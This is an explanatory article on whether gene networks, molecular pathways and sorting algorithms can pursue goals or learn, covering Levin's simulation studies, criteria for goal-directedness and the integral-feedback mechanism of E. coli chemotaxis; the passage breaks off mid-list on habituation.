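# Minimal agency without neurons: can gene networks, molecular pathways and sorting algorithms pursue goals and solve problems?

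## What is being claimed about systems without neurons?

Basal cognition is a research programme that looks for simple forms of memory, learning and decision-making in organisms and parts of organisms that have no nervous system. Its subjects include bacteria, slime moulds, plants and the networks of molecules inside a single cell. A wider programme, Diverse Intelligence, extends the search to engineered, hybrid and purely computational systems. Its best-known advocate is Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University. Critics often accept the measurements but object that words like "learn" and "goal" describe an observer's interpretation and add nothing to the mechanistic explanation.

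The simplest cases in this dispute come from two computer studies by Levin's group. In *Learning in Transcriptional Network Models*, Biswas, Clawson and Levin (2022) used a version of Pavlov's experiment with dogs to test 35 published mathematical models of gene, protein and metabolic networks. In each model, they looked for one molecule that changed the level of a target molecule when stimulated, and another that did not. They then stimulated the two together. In some of the simulated networks, stimulating the second molecule alone now changed the target's level, although the connections in the model had not changed.

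In *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024) studied an even simpler system, short programs that put a list of numbers in order. They gave each number its own copy of the sorting rule, so that no central program ran the sort, and disabled some of the numbers. The lists still came close to full order. The measured order sometimes dropped before rising further, which Zhang and colleagues call delayed gratification and interpret as the list working around its own damage. They used the program to model morphogenesis, the process by which cells form a body. When experimenters scramble a tadpole's facial organs, the eyes and mouth still move to the correct positions as the animal becomes a frog.

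No living cell took part in either study.

### How the two systems work

A gene is a stretch of DNA from which a cell makes RNA and, in most cases, a protein. Some proteins attach to the DNA near other genes and raise or lower their activity. A gene regulatory network (GRN) is a set of genes that affect one another in this way. The broader term "molecular pathway" refers to a chain or network of interacting molecules, often proteins that activate or deactivate each other, that carries a signal or controls a process in the cell.

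Researchers model such networks in two main ways. A Boolean model treats every gene as either on or off and gives each a rule for its next state. For example, if two genes, A and B, shut each other off, each will be on at the next step only if the other is off now. If one is on and the other is off, nothing changes. If both start off and update at the same time, they alternate forever between both on and both off.

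The alternative is a set of differential equations, which track amounts and not just on or off. Write a and b for the levels of the two gene products. A simple version of the same circuit is

da/dt = 4/(1 + b²) − a

with the mirror-image equation for b. The first term is production, which falls as B accumulates, and the second is decay. From any start with more A than B, the levels settle near a = 3.73 and b = 0.27. From any start with more B, they settle at the reverse. Each of these end states is an attractor: a state, or a repeating cycle of states, towards which a system settles from many starting points. Those starting points make up its basin of attraction. Biologists have long linked attractors to cell types, and *A neural network-based model framework for cell-fate decisions and development* (2024) gives each stage of a cell's differentiation its own pattern of gene activity with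 its own basin.

If A is high and someone supplies enough extra B from outside for long enough, the pair crosses into the other basin, and B stays high after the supply stops. Only the state has changed, not the equations, so a model network can have a memory without any rewiring. Biswas and colleagues compare simple memories of this kind to a latch, the electronic circuit that stays in whichever of two states a pulse last set.

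The comparison with brains rests on similar mathematics. *Stochasticity, Bistability and the Wisdom of Crowds*, a modelling study, points out that gene networks, like neural networks, can implement logic-like circuits, with a high or low protein concentration standing for one or zero. *Structural determinants of soft memory in recurrent biological networks* (2025), from outside Levin's group, argues that in general a network's computation does not depend on what the network is made of.

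A sorting algorithm is a fixed procedure for putting a list in order. Bubble sort compares neighbours along the list and swaps any pair in the wrong order, so 3, 1, 2 becomes 1, 3, 2 and then 1, 2, 3. Insertion sort builds up an ordered stretch on the left and moves each new number back until it fits. Selection sort finds the smallest remaining number and puts it in the next position. In the textbook versions, one program can read and move every number. In the cell-view versions that Zhang and colleagues wrote, each number (a "cell") acts on its own. The only rule in cell-view bubble sort is that a number moves left if it is smaller than its left neighbour and right if it is larger than its right neighbour. "Frozen" cells represent damage. Some never start a move but can be moved by others, and some cannot move at all.

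Sorting algorithms are a useful test case because anyone can read the whole mechanism in a few lines of code. Surprising behavior in a living cell may always be due to a molecule that nobody has found yet. With a sorting algorithm, that explanation is ruled out, so any remaining disagreement must be about how to describe the mechanism.

### What the learning terms mean

The vocabulary of learning comes from experiments on whole animals. Habituation is a response that weakens when a harmless stimulus is repeated. A snail pulls in when someone taps its shell, but after enough taps it barely reacts. Tiredness would look the same, so experimenters usually check that a different stimulus brings the response back. Scientific American's *Brains are not required when it comes to thinking and solving problems* reports that researchers jostled touch-me-nots until the leaves stopped folding, and that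 the leaves still didn't fold when jostled a month later. Sensitization is the opposite, a response that grows with repetition.

Associative conditioning involves two stimuli. Food makes a dog salivate without training, so food is the unconditioned stimulus and salivation is the unconditioned response. A bell does not make the dog salivate at first. After the dog has heard the bell at feeding time often enough, the bell alone makes it salivate and has become a conditioned stimulus. A careful experiment includes animals that get the bell and the food at unrelated times, since a dog that is merely excited may salivate at anything. *Synthetic biology routes to bio-artificial intelligence* notes that researchers have found associative conditioning in every bilaterally symmetrical animal they have studied.

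Applying these terms to molecules requires deciding what counts as the stimulus and what counts as the response. For a bacterium, *Stochasticity, Bistability and the Wisdom of Crowds* proposes treating heat, extreme acidity or a toxic chemical as the unconditioned stimulus, and the resulting broad change in protein levels as the response. Biswas and colleagues used a program that tried every way of assigning three different molecules as unconditioned stimulus, conditioned stimulus and response, which gives six assignments in a network of three molecules and 720 in a network of ten. A pretest then discarded any assignment in which the unconditioned stimulus (the "food") had no effect on the response or the conditioned stimulus (the "bell") already had one. They were therefore searching for a molecule that would serve as a bell, whereas an experimenter working with a dog chooses a bell and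 sees whether the dog learns. Habituation and sensitization show up only in the models built from differential equations, because a gene that can only be on or off cannot change its response gradually.

### Four claims that often run together

Someone who calls a gene network or a sorting list "cognitive" could mean any of these:

1. It behaves as if it had a goal.
2. It learns.
3. It is an agent.
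4. It has experience.

The claim about goals is the most modest. Zhang and colleagues use "goal" in what they call its minimal cybernetic sense, a target state that a system can reach to some extent despite obstacles. The system doesn't have to know or want anything. A thermostat meets this definition, and arguably so does a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl from wherever it is released.

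Reaching a target and learning are separate abilities, so evidence of one is not evidence of the other. Biswas and colleagues say a system has memory if past experience changes its future behaviour in a specific way, whatever the system is made of. By that definition the sorting list learns nothing, although it has a goal, because its rules stay fixed and every run starts from a freshly shuffled list. A latch does have memory, but it has no target that it works back to.

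Calling a system an agent means claiming that some unit has the goals and memories. *AI-driven automated discovery tools reveal diverse behavioral competencies of biological networks* does this in its opening lines, treating gene networks "as agents navigating a problem space". A problem space consists of the states a system could be in, the moves between them, and the states that count as solutions. For a list of 100 different numbers, the states are the roughly 10^158 possible orderings, the moves are swaps, and the solution is the sorted list. One can describe almost any changing system this way, so the description alone cannot establish agency. Levin (2022) sets a stricter standard in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, where the hallmarks of a "Self" are pursuing goals, having memories that tie separate experiences together, and being the thing that rewards and punishments act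 on, all at a larger scale than any of its parts could manage. The sorting list meets at most the condition about goals, and Zhang and colleagues write only of "the beginnings of minimal agency".

The dispute over gene networks and sorting lists is about goals, learning and agency, and neither experiment tests for experience. Biswas and colleagues open their paper by saying that the first-person experience of humans and other animals requires a brain. Rodriguez-Vergara, Rostowski and Husbands, in *Strange (mental) machines* (2025), observe that most researchers on simple life stay agnostic about experience. The exceptions are the enactivists, who see mind as growing out of a living thing's effort to keep itself going.

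Popular accounts conflate these four capacities. The Scientific American article moves from cells that store information to the suggestion that "maybe minds are everywhere" within a few paragraphs. Levin would resist drawing firm lines between the capacities. He sees only differences of degree, so he recommends dropping the quotation marks from phrases like *it "knows"*. But even if each capacity comes in degrees, a small amount of one is not evidence of a small amount of another.

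### From Jennings to the present

In *Behavior of the Lower Organisms* (1906), the American zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings described how *Stentor*, a trumpet-shaped single-celled pond creature, responds to a stream of irritating particles. First it bends away. If the particles keep coming, it reverses the beating of its cilia, then contracts into its tube, and finally lets go and swims off. Jennings thought that if an amoeba were a large animal, people would attribute hunger and desire to it for the same reasons they attribute them to a dog.

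The idea of a goal without a mind behind it owes most to "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology", a short 1943 paper by the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow. They analysed purposeful behaviour as feedback, in which a system compares where it is with a target and acts to reduce the difference, as a torpedo does when it homes in on a ship. This analysis made purpose a respectable concept for engineers, and the cybernetic idea of a goal comes from it.

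In the 2000s Pamela Lyon, Marc van Duijn, Fred Keijzer and others asked what the simplest case of cognition would be, and bacteria became a favourite example. *Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms* (2008) presented a theoretical design for a gene circuit that would learn an association. According to Scientific American, Lyon coined the name "basal cognition" in 2018. Levin and the philosopher Daniel Dennett brought the idea to a general audience in their 2020 essay "Cognition all the way down", which urged biologists to think of cells as agents with agendas, though unthinking ones. Dennett had long argued for an "intentional stance", which means predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and goals. In 2021 a theme issue of the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions B* collected the field's work.

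### TAME and the cognitive light cone

Levin's 2022 paper, known as TAME, is the programme's fullest statement. It places every system on a continuum of agency, according to what someone would have to do to change the system's behaviour. Changing how a mechanical clock behaves requires altering its hardware. A thermostat can be adjusted by changing its set point, without knowing how it gets there. An animal will respond to rewards and punishments, and a human being may respond to an argument. Levin calls this an axis of persuadability. The further along it a system lies, the less one needs to know about its internal workings to control it. For example, people have trained pigeons to tell videos of dancing from videos of martial arts without directly manipulating their neurons.

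On this view, experiments determine where a system belongs on the axis. Under TAME, a thermos doesn't count as knowing whether to keep its contents hot or cold, because no theory of thermos cognition improves on thermodynamics. Levin expects that biologists have placed gene networks too low. If a network can be trained, a timed series of drug doses might do what otherwise takes gene therapy. *AI-Guided Resetting of Memories in Gene Regulatory Network Models* (2025) reports using further stimuli to erase memories in simulated networks. Training is also supposed to require less knowledge of the network, but so far that is mostly a promise. Biswas and colleagues found their effective stimuli by running the full equations for every assignment of roles, which takes a good deal more knowledge of the network than a pigeon trainer has of the pigeon.

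Levin argues for a continuum mainly from evolution and engineering. No parent without "true" cognition ever gave birth to a child that had it, and laboratories can now build hybrids with almost any mixture of living cells and machinery, so any sharp line would be arbitrary. This is a good argument against a sharp line but a weaker one for putting gene networks on the scale at all, because a smooth series of intermediates can also connect things that have a property to things that lack it entirely, as the thermos seems to. Levin also rejects Morgan's Canon, the rule in animal psychology against explaining behaviour by higher faculties when lower ones will do. The rule is meant to stop people from seeing minds where there are none, but Levin thinks that failing to recognise minds where they exist has done medicine more harm.

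The "cognitive light cone" is TAME's way of comparing very different kinds of agents. It marks how far away in space and time the largest goals lie that a system can represent and work towards, not how far the system can sense. A bacterium following a sugar gradient has a tiny cone. A rat remembers and plans a little, but it cannot care about what will happen in the next town two months from now, while a person can spend a lifetime working on the future of the planet. The name comes from relativity, where a light cone bounds the events that a signal can reach. Levin presents the diagram as a schematic, and nobody has measured the cones of the bacterium, the rat or the person. The sorting example shows why the idea still appeals to his group. In cell-view bubble sort, each number interacts only with its neighbours, yet the resulting order extends across the whole list.

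More recent work compares systems without first deciding which ones are cognitive. *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026), which Levin co-authored, arranges systems without brains along three axes: spatial complexity, computational complexity and the role of development. Bacteria, slime moulds, organoids (miniature organ-like tissues grown in a dish) and xenobots (small moving clumps of frog cells) all appear in this space, with large empty regions between them. Their positions are relative, and the distances between them are not exact measurements. Solé and colleagues see the gaps partly as designs that neither evolution nor engineering has produced yet. They also acknowledge the rival view that cognition requires a particular kind of architecture, and that looser definitions would include any system that responds to anything. Rodriguez-Vergara and colleagues take a middle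 position, keeping "cognition" for living things and using "protocognition" for the mechanisms that make intelligence possible but existed before life did.

A slime mould in a maze ends up along a short path between two food sources, and writers often cite this as problem-solving by a brainless organism. In *Cognition spaces*, Solé and colleagues attribute the result to both the mould and the maze, which a person built. The mould's tubes thicken where the flow is strong, the maze restricts where they can grow, and together these produce the short path.

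## What must a system do before we can say it pursues a goal?

The cybernetic idea of a goal is the easiest to test, because we can push a system off course and see whether it comes back. But a marble in a bowl also comes back, and few people think reaching the bottom is its goal. Philosophers call this problem overbreadth. Most of the stricter criteria are meant to exclude the marble without also excluding bacteria or people.

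### Feedback and detours

One way to exclude the marble is to set requirements for how the system works internally. *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (Lee and McShea, 2020) reviews the main proposals. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow required feedback from the goal. The philosopher Ernest Nagel required several parts that respond to one another to cancel a deviation. Unlike a marble, a homing torpedo has such parts, which turn the rudder when the sound of the target ship comes from a new direction.

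Nagel's requirement would also exclude some gene circuits. In the circuit described earlier, genes A and B shut each other off. If A is high but drops a little, B rises slightly, which cuts A's production further. A recovers only because its production still exceeds its decay, and B's response slows the recovery. So a system can return to an attractor without any part correcting the error.

But pursuing a goal does not always require feedback from it. Israel Scheffler pointed out in 1959 that people can search for the Holy Grail, even though it does not exist and so cannot send them signals.

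In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James proposed testing whether a system finds another way to the same end when something blocks its path. If someone builds a wall between Romeo and Juliet, Romeo climbs it or finds another way around. Iron filings rush towards a magnet, but if a card covers the magnet, they press against the card forever and never go around its edge. Their path is fixed, so they reach the magnet only if nothing happens to be in the way. Levin's group takes its definition of intelligence from James, and *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0* (Chis-Ciure and Levin, 2025) adds that the obstacles should be unforeseen.

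It is hard to say what counts as a detour, since water also flows around a rock. In 2010 István Lagzi and colleagues put an oil droplet in a liquid-filled maze with a source of acid at one exit, and the droplet travelled to the acid by the shortest path. Brancazio and Meyer explain in *Minimal Model Explanations of Cognition* that the acid spreads from the exit through the channels and forms its strongest gradient along the shortest route. The droplet simply follows that gradient, so diffusion has largely determined its route before it moves.

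A better test, modeled on James's card, would be to block the route with a membrane that lets acid through but stops oil. Given the mechanism, the droplet should press against the membrane just as the filings press against the card. If it backed away and took a longer route, we would need a new explanation.

### Measuring goal-directedness

Lee and McShea ask how goal-directed a system is, and leave open which systems deserve the name. They measure two properties. Persistence is the tendency to move towards the goal after a disturbance:

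P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

N is the number of moves, G is the number that go towards the goal, and R is the share of moves that would go towards it by chance. In open space along one dimension, R is 0.5. R changes near a wall because the wall rules out some moves. A system that always moves towards its goal scores 1, and one that moves at random scores about 0.

Persistence has been measured in recordings of the bacterium *E. coli* in a channel with an attractive chemical at one end. *E. coli* swims straight for a while, tumbles into a random new direction and swims again, with longer runs when the concentration is rising. Its persistence was only about 0.04 along most of the channel, meaning that about 52 of every 100 half-second movements went toward the chemical.

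Plasticity is the ability to reach the goal efficiently from different distances. Lee and McShea plot the length of the path against the starting distance and measure plasticity as Q = 1/S, where S is the slope of the line. If each extra millimetre of distance adds 2.5 millimetres of path, Q is 0.4. Straight paths to the goal give a Q of 1. Someone who zigzags constantly but always gets slightly closer has high persistence and low plasticity.

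A marble sinking through syrup to the bottom of a bowl never overshoots, so it scores 1 on both measures, far above the bacterium. In a dry bowl, the same marble swings back and forth, moving away from the bottom almost as often as towards it, so its persistence is near 0. The high score in syrup doesn't refute the measures, because Lee and McShea say explicitly that no score can show that a system is goal-directed. The measures are for comparing systems that already qualify as goal-directed, or one system under different conditions.

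### What the goal is for

None of this explains why the bottom of the bowl should count as a target and not just the place where marbles stop. Pamela Lyon's definition of cognition offers an answer for living things. She defines cognition as the mechanisms an organism has for "becoming familiar with, valuing, and interacting productively with features of its environment" to meet its needs, above all survival, growth and reproduction. On this view, food is a target for a bacterium because the bacterium needs it.

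Lyon models her approach to cognition on how biologists define respiration, which is by what it does for an organism. That definition lets them study respiration in very different bodies without first choosing one as the standard. In *The Human Stain*, Lyon and Keijzer compare starting from human cognition to staining a sample for the microscope. The stain makes certain features stand out, and researchers then take those features to be the ones that matter.

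This definition includes bacteria but excludes the two systems in this dispute, a mathematical model of a gene network and a list of numbers, because neither has needs. A gene network in a living cell, however, may be one of the mechanisms Lyon has in mind.

Psychologists who study animals usually mean something narrower by "goal-directed behaviour", and the philosopher Samir Okasha treats their debate separately from the older one about apparent purpose in nature. In a standard experiment, researchers train a rat to press a lever for food and then, away from the lever, make the rat ill after it eats that food. Pressing out of habit would continue as before, so if the rat now presses less, even though the lever has never delivered anything unpleasant, its pressing depends on what it expects and how much it values the result.

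### Adams's demand for representation

Fred Adams (2018) has the strictest requirements. He thinks that cognition requires internal representations that are about something, present it under a particular aspect, and can be wrong. A person can think that a room is getting warmer without thinking that the average kinetic energy of its air molecules is rising, although these are the same event, whereas a thermostat cannot respond to one without responding to the other. Smoke carries information about fire, but it cannot be wrong, because smoke without fire is not a false statement. Adams thinks that plants and bacteria process information in the way that smoke carries it and that their behaviour is hardwired. *The Philosophy Of Plant Cognition*, by Ortin, reports that he likened plants to garage doors.

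Adams also accuses the basal-cognition programme of equivocation, which means using a word in two senses within one argument. An example is the argument that gene networks are cognitive because they learn and learning is a cognitive process. If "learn" means "change behaviour as a result of past stimulation", gene networks may learn, but it is doubtful that such learning is cognitive, since a latch does it too. If "learn" means "acquire something like a belief", then learning is cognitive, but nobody has shown that gene networks do it.

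Sims, in *A Continuum of Intentionality*, accepts that cognition must be about something but denies that this requires concepts. Cognitive scientists study many behaviours that don't seem to involve concepts. A baseball outfielder, for example, can catch a fly ball by running so that the ball stays steady in the field of view, without needing to represent its trajectory. Sims therefore proposes a continuum from "weak" to "strong" intentionality (philosophers' term for being about something). Some strains of wild yeast are at the weak end. When glucose starts to fall, they begin making the resource-intensive machinery for digesting another sugar, galactose, before the glucose runs out. This response can be mistaken, since the dip may turn out to be temporary.

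This is a good reply to the claim that cognitive science studies only conceptual thought, but it is less convincing about yeast. The outfielder is a person with beliefs about baseball, so research on catching does not show that a creature with no concepts would count as cognitive. A sceptic can also say that the yeast has a switch that trips at a certain glucose level, and that evolution set the level early. Sims excludes simple feedback loops and requires flexible behaviour that gives up some short-term stability for the organism's long-term survival. This rules out thermostats, but Sims leaves open how many organisms it also rules out.

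Chis-Ciure and Levin use flatworms to try to meet Adams's conditions directly. A stable electrical pattern across a flatworm's tissue determines how many heads will grow after an injury. Experimenters can rewrite the pattern while the worm still has its original number of heads, so the pattern is about a future body, not the current one. This makes it a serious candidate for a state that is about something and can be wrong. The case for meeting the condition about aspects is weaker. They note that the pattern is an arbitrary code that cells interpret, but a code can be arbitrary without presenting its object under one aspect and not another.

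### Does ancestry matter?

In *What Could Cognition Be, If Not Human Cognition?*, Carrie Figdor (2022) draws on evolutionary biology to object that similar function is a poor guide to whether two traits are the same. Figdor agrees with Lyon that humans should not be the standard for cognition, just as nobody treats the cat's skull as the standard for skulls. But biologists decide whether two species share a trait by tracing its descent. By that test, a human canine tooth and a narwhal's tusk are versions of the same tooth, while fly and mammal eyes are separate traits, even though both see and the same gene helps to build them.

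Basal-cognition researchers define decision-making, roughly, as combining information from several sources and acting on it, and they attribute it to bacteria, plants and people. If all three share the same ability, it must have persisted through the origin of complex cells and multicellular bodies. Figdor accepts that this is possible, but thinks researchers attribute such functions far more readily than they can trace them, a practice Figdor calls "freewheeling".

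Chis-Ciure and Levin answer that nobody observes another mind directly, so calling a system cognitive amounts to claiming that certain tools, "from cybernetics to psychoanalysis", work on it. They regard such claims as relative to an observer and justified only by new discoveries and capabilities. This test would limit careless claims, but it doesn't answer Figdor's question, which is whether a bacterium and a dog have the same ability. It shows only whether the same methods work on both, and they might do so for unrelated reasons. A sorting list has no ancestors, so any likeness between it and an animal can only be of the kind that Figdor calls superficial.

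Some philosophers think the search for a definition of cognition is a mistake. Brancazio and Meyer quote Colin Allen, who expects scientific progress to make disputes over its boundary pointless. Another argument is that a definition would have to capture either the everyday notion of cognition or a genuine scientific category, and that it can do neither. In *What is cognitive about plant cognition*, the philosopher Jonny Lee suggests that viewing plants as cognitive may be useful mainly for guiding research into particular abilities. This skepticism about definitions seems right for "cognition", since researchers can do good experiments without defining it. It works less well for "learned an association" or "worked around an obstacle", because those phrases report experimental results, and readers need to know what would have counted as failure.

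### The criteria applied

| Criterion | Marble in a bowl | Thermostat | Maze droplet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches a target despite disturbance | Yes, without feedback | Yes, through feedback | Yes, while the gradient lasts |
| Reaches a fixed end by varying means (James) | No; a ridge stops it | No; if the heater breaks, it has no alternative | Not shown; the gradient already runs around the walls |
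| Persistence and plasticity (Lee and McShea) | Persistence from near 0 to 1, depending on friction | Measurable on a scale of temperature | Probably high, after a correction for the walls |
| Meets an organism's needs (Lyon) | No | No; it serves the people in the house | No; reaching the acid does not sustain it |
| Has representations that are about something, under an aspect, and can be wrong (Adams) | No | No; a nearby lamp can mislead it, but it has no concept of heat | No |

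A system can meet a more demanding criterion and still fail a less demanding one. A chess program finds new ways to reach a fixed end, though it has no needs. Bacteria do have needs, but *E. coli* has essentially one way of steering towards food.

### What toy systems can show

If the droplet fails most of these tests, people interested in minds may reasonably ask why they should study it, or a sorting list. McGivern argues in *Active materials* (2019) that such a system is a minimal model of cognition only if it belongs to the same class as the systems it models. The argument draws on physics, where a crude simulation of particles hopping on a grid reproduces the flow of real fluids because it shares the few features that matter for flow, such as the conservation of momentum. In that sense the simulation is itself an example of flow. By the same reasoning, the droplet is a good minimal model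 of cognition only if it is itself cognitive.

Brancazio and Meyer reject the choice, arguing that cognitive behaviours, unlike flows, don't share a short list of physical features. On their working definition, a behaviour is cognitive if it links sensing to movement to serve the system's own needs, and nothing in the droplet's chemistry does that. They value toy systems for a different reason, which they take from the work of Randall Beer. Beer evolved simulated agents with very small neural networks that could tell circles from diamonds without any internal symbols for the shapes. Even if these agents weren't cognitive, they showed that we can do without a kind of explanation many people had assumed to be necessary.

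Suppose a sorting algorithm of a few lines, with no memory or foresight, can move away from a goal and then reach it. Zhang and colleagues see in this the beginnings of minimal agency. One could equally conclude that this behavior requires no agency, and that the same behavior in an animal is weaker evidence of foresight than it seemed.

### Morgan's Canon and four checks

Conwy Lloyd Morgan's 1894 rule against needlessly invoking higher mental faculties to explain animal behavior came from cases such as that of his terrier, which could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with its head. Morgan had watched the dog push its head between the railings in one place after another until the latch happened to lift, and had seen the successful movement gradually replace the others. A visitor who hadn't seen this might have thought that the dog understood latches. Morgan later added that the rule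 allows a higher explanation if there is independent evidence that the animal has the higher faculty.

Levin's objection, that overlooking real minds does medicine more harm than imagining false ones, is a good reason to try training a gene network, but not to lower the standard for the result. Chis-Ciure and Levin also warn against holding every system to criteria that psychologists developed for animals with brains. They still want cognitive descriptions to prove more fruitful than conventional ones, which means that someone has to make the comparison. Four checks would make it a fair one:

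1. *A matched control.* The comparison system should get everything except the factor that supposedly matters. The dogs that get the bell and the food at unrelated times are one example.

2. *A null model.* Researchers need to know how well a system without the goal would do in the same setting. Chis-Ciure and Levin insist that a random searcher must have the same moves available, at the same costs, because a handicapped one would make almost anything look intelligent. Even a fair null model is a low bar, since the marble in syrup clears it easily.

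3. *A simpler explanation, tested and rejected.* It is not enough to mention the simpler explanation and call it implausible. For the droplet, the simpler explanation is that it follows a gradient, and the membrane experiment would test it.

4. *A prediction that the simpler explanation does not make.* Slime moulds avoid their own slime trails, which mark places they have already searched, but they stop avoiding them when no fresh ground is left. Brancazio and Meyer take this as a sign that the mould responds to its needs, whereas droplets that avoid their own waste trails show no such flexibility. But a mould with slime on every side would feel an equal push from all directions, and could cross the slime for that reason alone. Comparing hungry moulds with well-fed ones would be more telling. With a sorting list, running the code already predicts every move, so a description in terms of goals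 has to compete with the best short description that leaves them out.

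## How can a few molecules correct an error or store an association?

*E. coli* steers towards food with a handful of proteins, and biologists know roughly what each one does. The claim that the bacterium pursues a goal therefore has to be weighed against a detailed mechanical description. The cell is too small to compare the concentration of a chemical at its front and back, so it compares the current concentration with that of a moment ago. It swims straight for about a second at a time between tumbles. While an attractive chemical is getting more concentrated, it tumbles less often, so its straight runs last longer.

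This works only if the tumbling rate returns to normal once the concentration stops changing. Otherwise a cell in a rich patch would hardly tumble and could no longer detect which direction was richer. This full return to the old rate, called exact adaptation, lets *E. coli* follow gradients against background concentrations that differ by a factor of 100,000.

### How the bacterium resets its sensor

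The signal starts at a receptor, a protein that spans the cell's membrane and binds the attractant outside. An enzyme called CheA is attached to the receptor inside the cell. When the receptor is active, CheA attaches a phosphate group to itself and passes it to another protein, CheY. CheY then drifts to the motors that turn the bacterium's flagella and makes the cell tumble. Attractant makes the receptor less active, so less CheY carries phosphate and the cell tumbles less.

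A slower process undoes this. An enzyme called CheR attaches small chemical tags, called methyl groups, to the receptors, which makes them more likely to be active. Another enzyme, CheB, removes the tags. In the minutes after attractant arrives, the receptors gain tags until their activity returns to its starting level. Each concentration of attractant requires a different number of tags, which raises the question of why the receptors stop gaining them at the right point.

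Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, proposed a simple answer. They assumed that CheR works at a constant speed and that CheB removes tags only from active receptors. If m is the level of methylation and a is the share of receptors that are active, a simplified version of their equation is

dm/dt = kR − kB·a

The attractant doesn't appear in it, so with kR = 0.1 and kB = 0.3, m can stop changing only when a is one third, whatever the concentration outside.

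Suppose, for illustration, that a = m/(1 + L), where L is the amount of attractant. With no attractant, m and a both settle at one third. If L rises to 1, the activity immediately halves to one sixth. CheB now removes tags at a rate of 0.05 while CheR still adds them at 0.1, so m rises until it reaches two thirds, which returns the activity to one third.

Engineers call this integral feedback. The equation can be written as dm/dt = kB(1/3 − a), so m is a running total of how far, and for how long, the activity has strayed from one third. It keeps changing as long as any error remains. The activity would no longer return exactly to one third if CheB also slowly removed tags from every receptor, active or not. If we subtracted a term such as 0.05m to represent this leak, the resting activity would be 0.29 without attractant and 0.25 at L = 1.

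Earlier models avoided such drift with reaction rates chosen to cancel it, an approach that fails as soon as any rate changes. Barkai and Leibler's model needed no such tuning. When they randomly doubled or halved all its rates and enzyme amounts at once, more than 80% of the altered models still came within 15% of perfect adaptation. The time they took to adapt varied a great deal, however, and the model predicts that the resting activity depends on how much enzyme the cell has. In the equation above, doubling kR likewise moves the resting activity from one third to two thirds, but after a disturbance the activity still returns exactly to two thirds.

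In 1999 Uri Alon and colleagues tested the prediction in bacteria they had engineered so that they could control the amount of CheR. The online course chapter *Exact adaptation in the chemotaxis pathway*, from Biocircuits, gives their measurements. As CheR went from 0.4 to nearly 6 times its normal level, the time to adapt to a dose of attractant fell from 22 minutes to 1 minute, and the steady tumbling rate rose from about 0.19 to 0.65 tumbles per second. Precision is the steady tumbling rate without attractant divided by the rate after adapting to it, so a value of 1 means exact adaptation. It stayed between 0.82 and 1.16, with no clear trend.

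Alon's group also tested a rival explanation. CheA passes phosphate to CheB as well as to CheY. The phosphate speeds CheB up, and many researchers had thought that this loop produced exact adaptation. Bacteria with a version of CheB that cannot receive the phosphate still adapted.

Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000), in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, used control theory to show that integral feedback is built into Barkai and Leibler's model. They also argued that any mechanism that adapts perfectly, and keeps doing so when its parts change, must contain some form of integral feedback. This matters for the wider dispute because it lets researchers infer a mechanism from behaviour: a cell that returns exactly to its old activity, even after someone has changed its enzymes, probably uses integral feedback.

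Neumann, Vladimirov and colleagues (2014), in *Imprecision of Adaptation in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis*, found that adaptation in *E. coli* became less precise as the concentration of attractant rose. The toy equation suggests one way this could happen. If m can't go above 1 because every site on the receptor already has its tag, then at L = 3 the activity gets stuck at one quarter.

### Is the resting level a goal?

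By the cybernetic definition, an activity of one third is a goal, since the system returns to it after a disturbance. The bacterium isn't disqualified just because, as a sceptic can object, one third is only the ratio of two reaction rates and the cell has no separate record of it. A thermostat's set point is also just a physical fact about the device, such as the tension of a spring.

A better objection is that *E. coli* does little to protect the value. When Alon's group changed the amount of CheR, the cells settled at a new tumbling rate and then kept returning to that one. Mutants with an unusual tumbling rate but normal adaptation follow gradients about as well as ordinary cells, whereas mutants that adapt only partly do badly. So the cell needs its activity to return to a resting level, but the exact level doesn't matter much. That level looks more like a by-product of resetting the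 sensor than a goal of the cell. If we want to attribute a goal to the bacterium, reaching food is a better candidate, and nothing in the equation for m refers to food.

Another bacterium, *Bacillus subtilis*, may be different. It has two additional feedback loops, and the model in *Design and Diversity in Bacterial Chemotaxis* predicts that they keep its steady level of phosphate-carrying CheY the same even when the amounts of CheR and CheB change. If experiments confirm this, there would be a stronger case that the cell regulates this level.

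In *Grounding cognition*, Bechtel and Bich (2021) argue that control of this general kind is already cognitive. They distinguish production mechanisms, which obtain food, repair the body or move it, from control mechanisms, which select when and how the production mechanisms run. In *E. coli*, the motors would be production mechanisms and the receptor pathway a control mechanism. A control mechanism has to measure conditions and evaluate possible actions, which Bechtel and Bich count as making a decision. Every organism must make such decisions because its surroundings vary and its body keeps breaking down. An organism typically has many control mechanisms, and no single one controls all the others.

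*Decision Making in Plants* defends this view against the objection that it makes every process in a cell a decision. Only identifiable mechanisms that measure something and assess it against what keeps the organism viable would count as making decisions. This excludes the thermostat and the oil droplet, much as Lyon's definition does.

Much depends on what "evaluate" means, though. In the equation for m, the only evaluation is the difference between two reaction rates, and it counts as an evaluation because of how the result serves the bacterium. The result really does serve the bacterium, but someone who calls the pathway a regulator can make all the same predictions about when the cell will tumble next. Bechtel and Bich have a good argument that the pathway matters to the organism in a way that no part of a thermostat matters to the thermostat. Whether that makes the pathway cognitive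 depends on whether one accepts a definition like Lyon's.

### Responses that fade with repetition

The methylation level is a simple memory, since it reflects the concentration that the cell has recently been in. But exact adaptation is a response to a stimulus that stays on. Habituation requires the response to weaken over a series of separate stimuli, and psychologists expect more of it than that. Richard Thompson and Alden Spencer listed nine hallmarks of habituation in 1966, and a 2009 revision made it ten. Seven of them involve only one kind of stimulus:

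- The response declines to a plateau.
- It recovers, at least partly, after a rest.
- After several rounds of training and rest, it declines faster or further.
- More frequent stimuli make it decline in fewer repetitions, and also make it recover sooner.
- Weaker stimuli make it decline faster or further.
- Stimuli that continue after the plateau can still delay recovery.
- Some effects last for hours, days or weeks.

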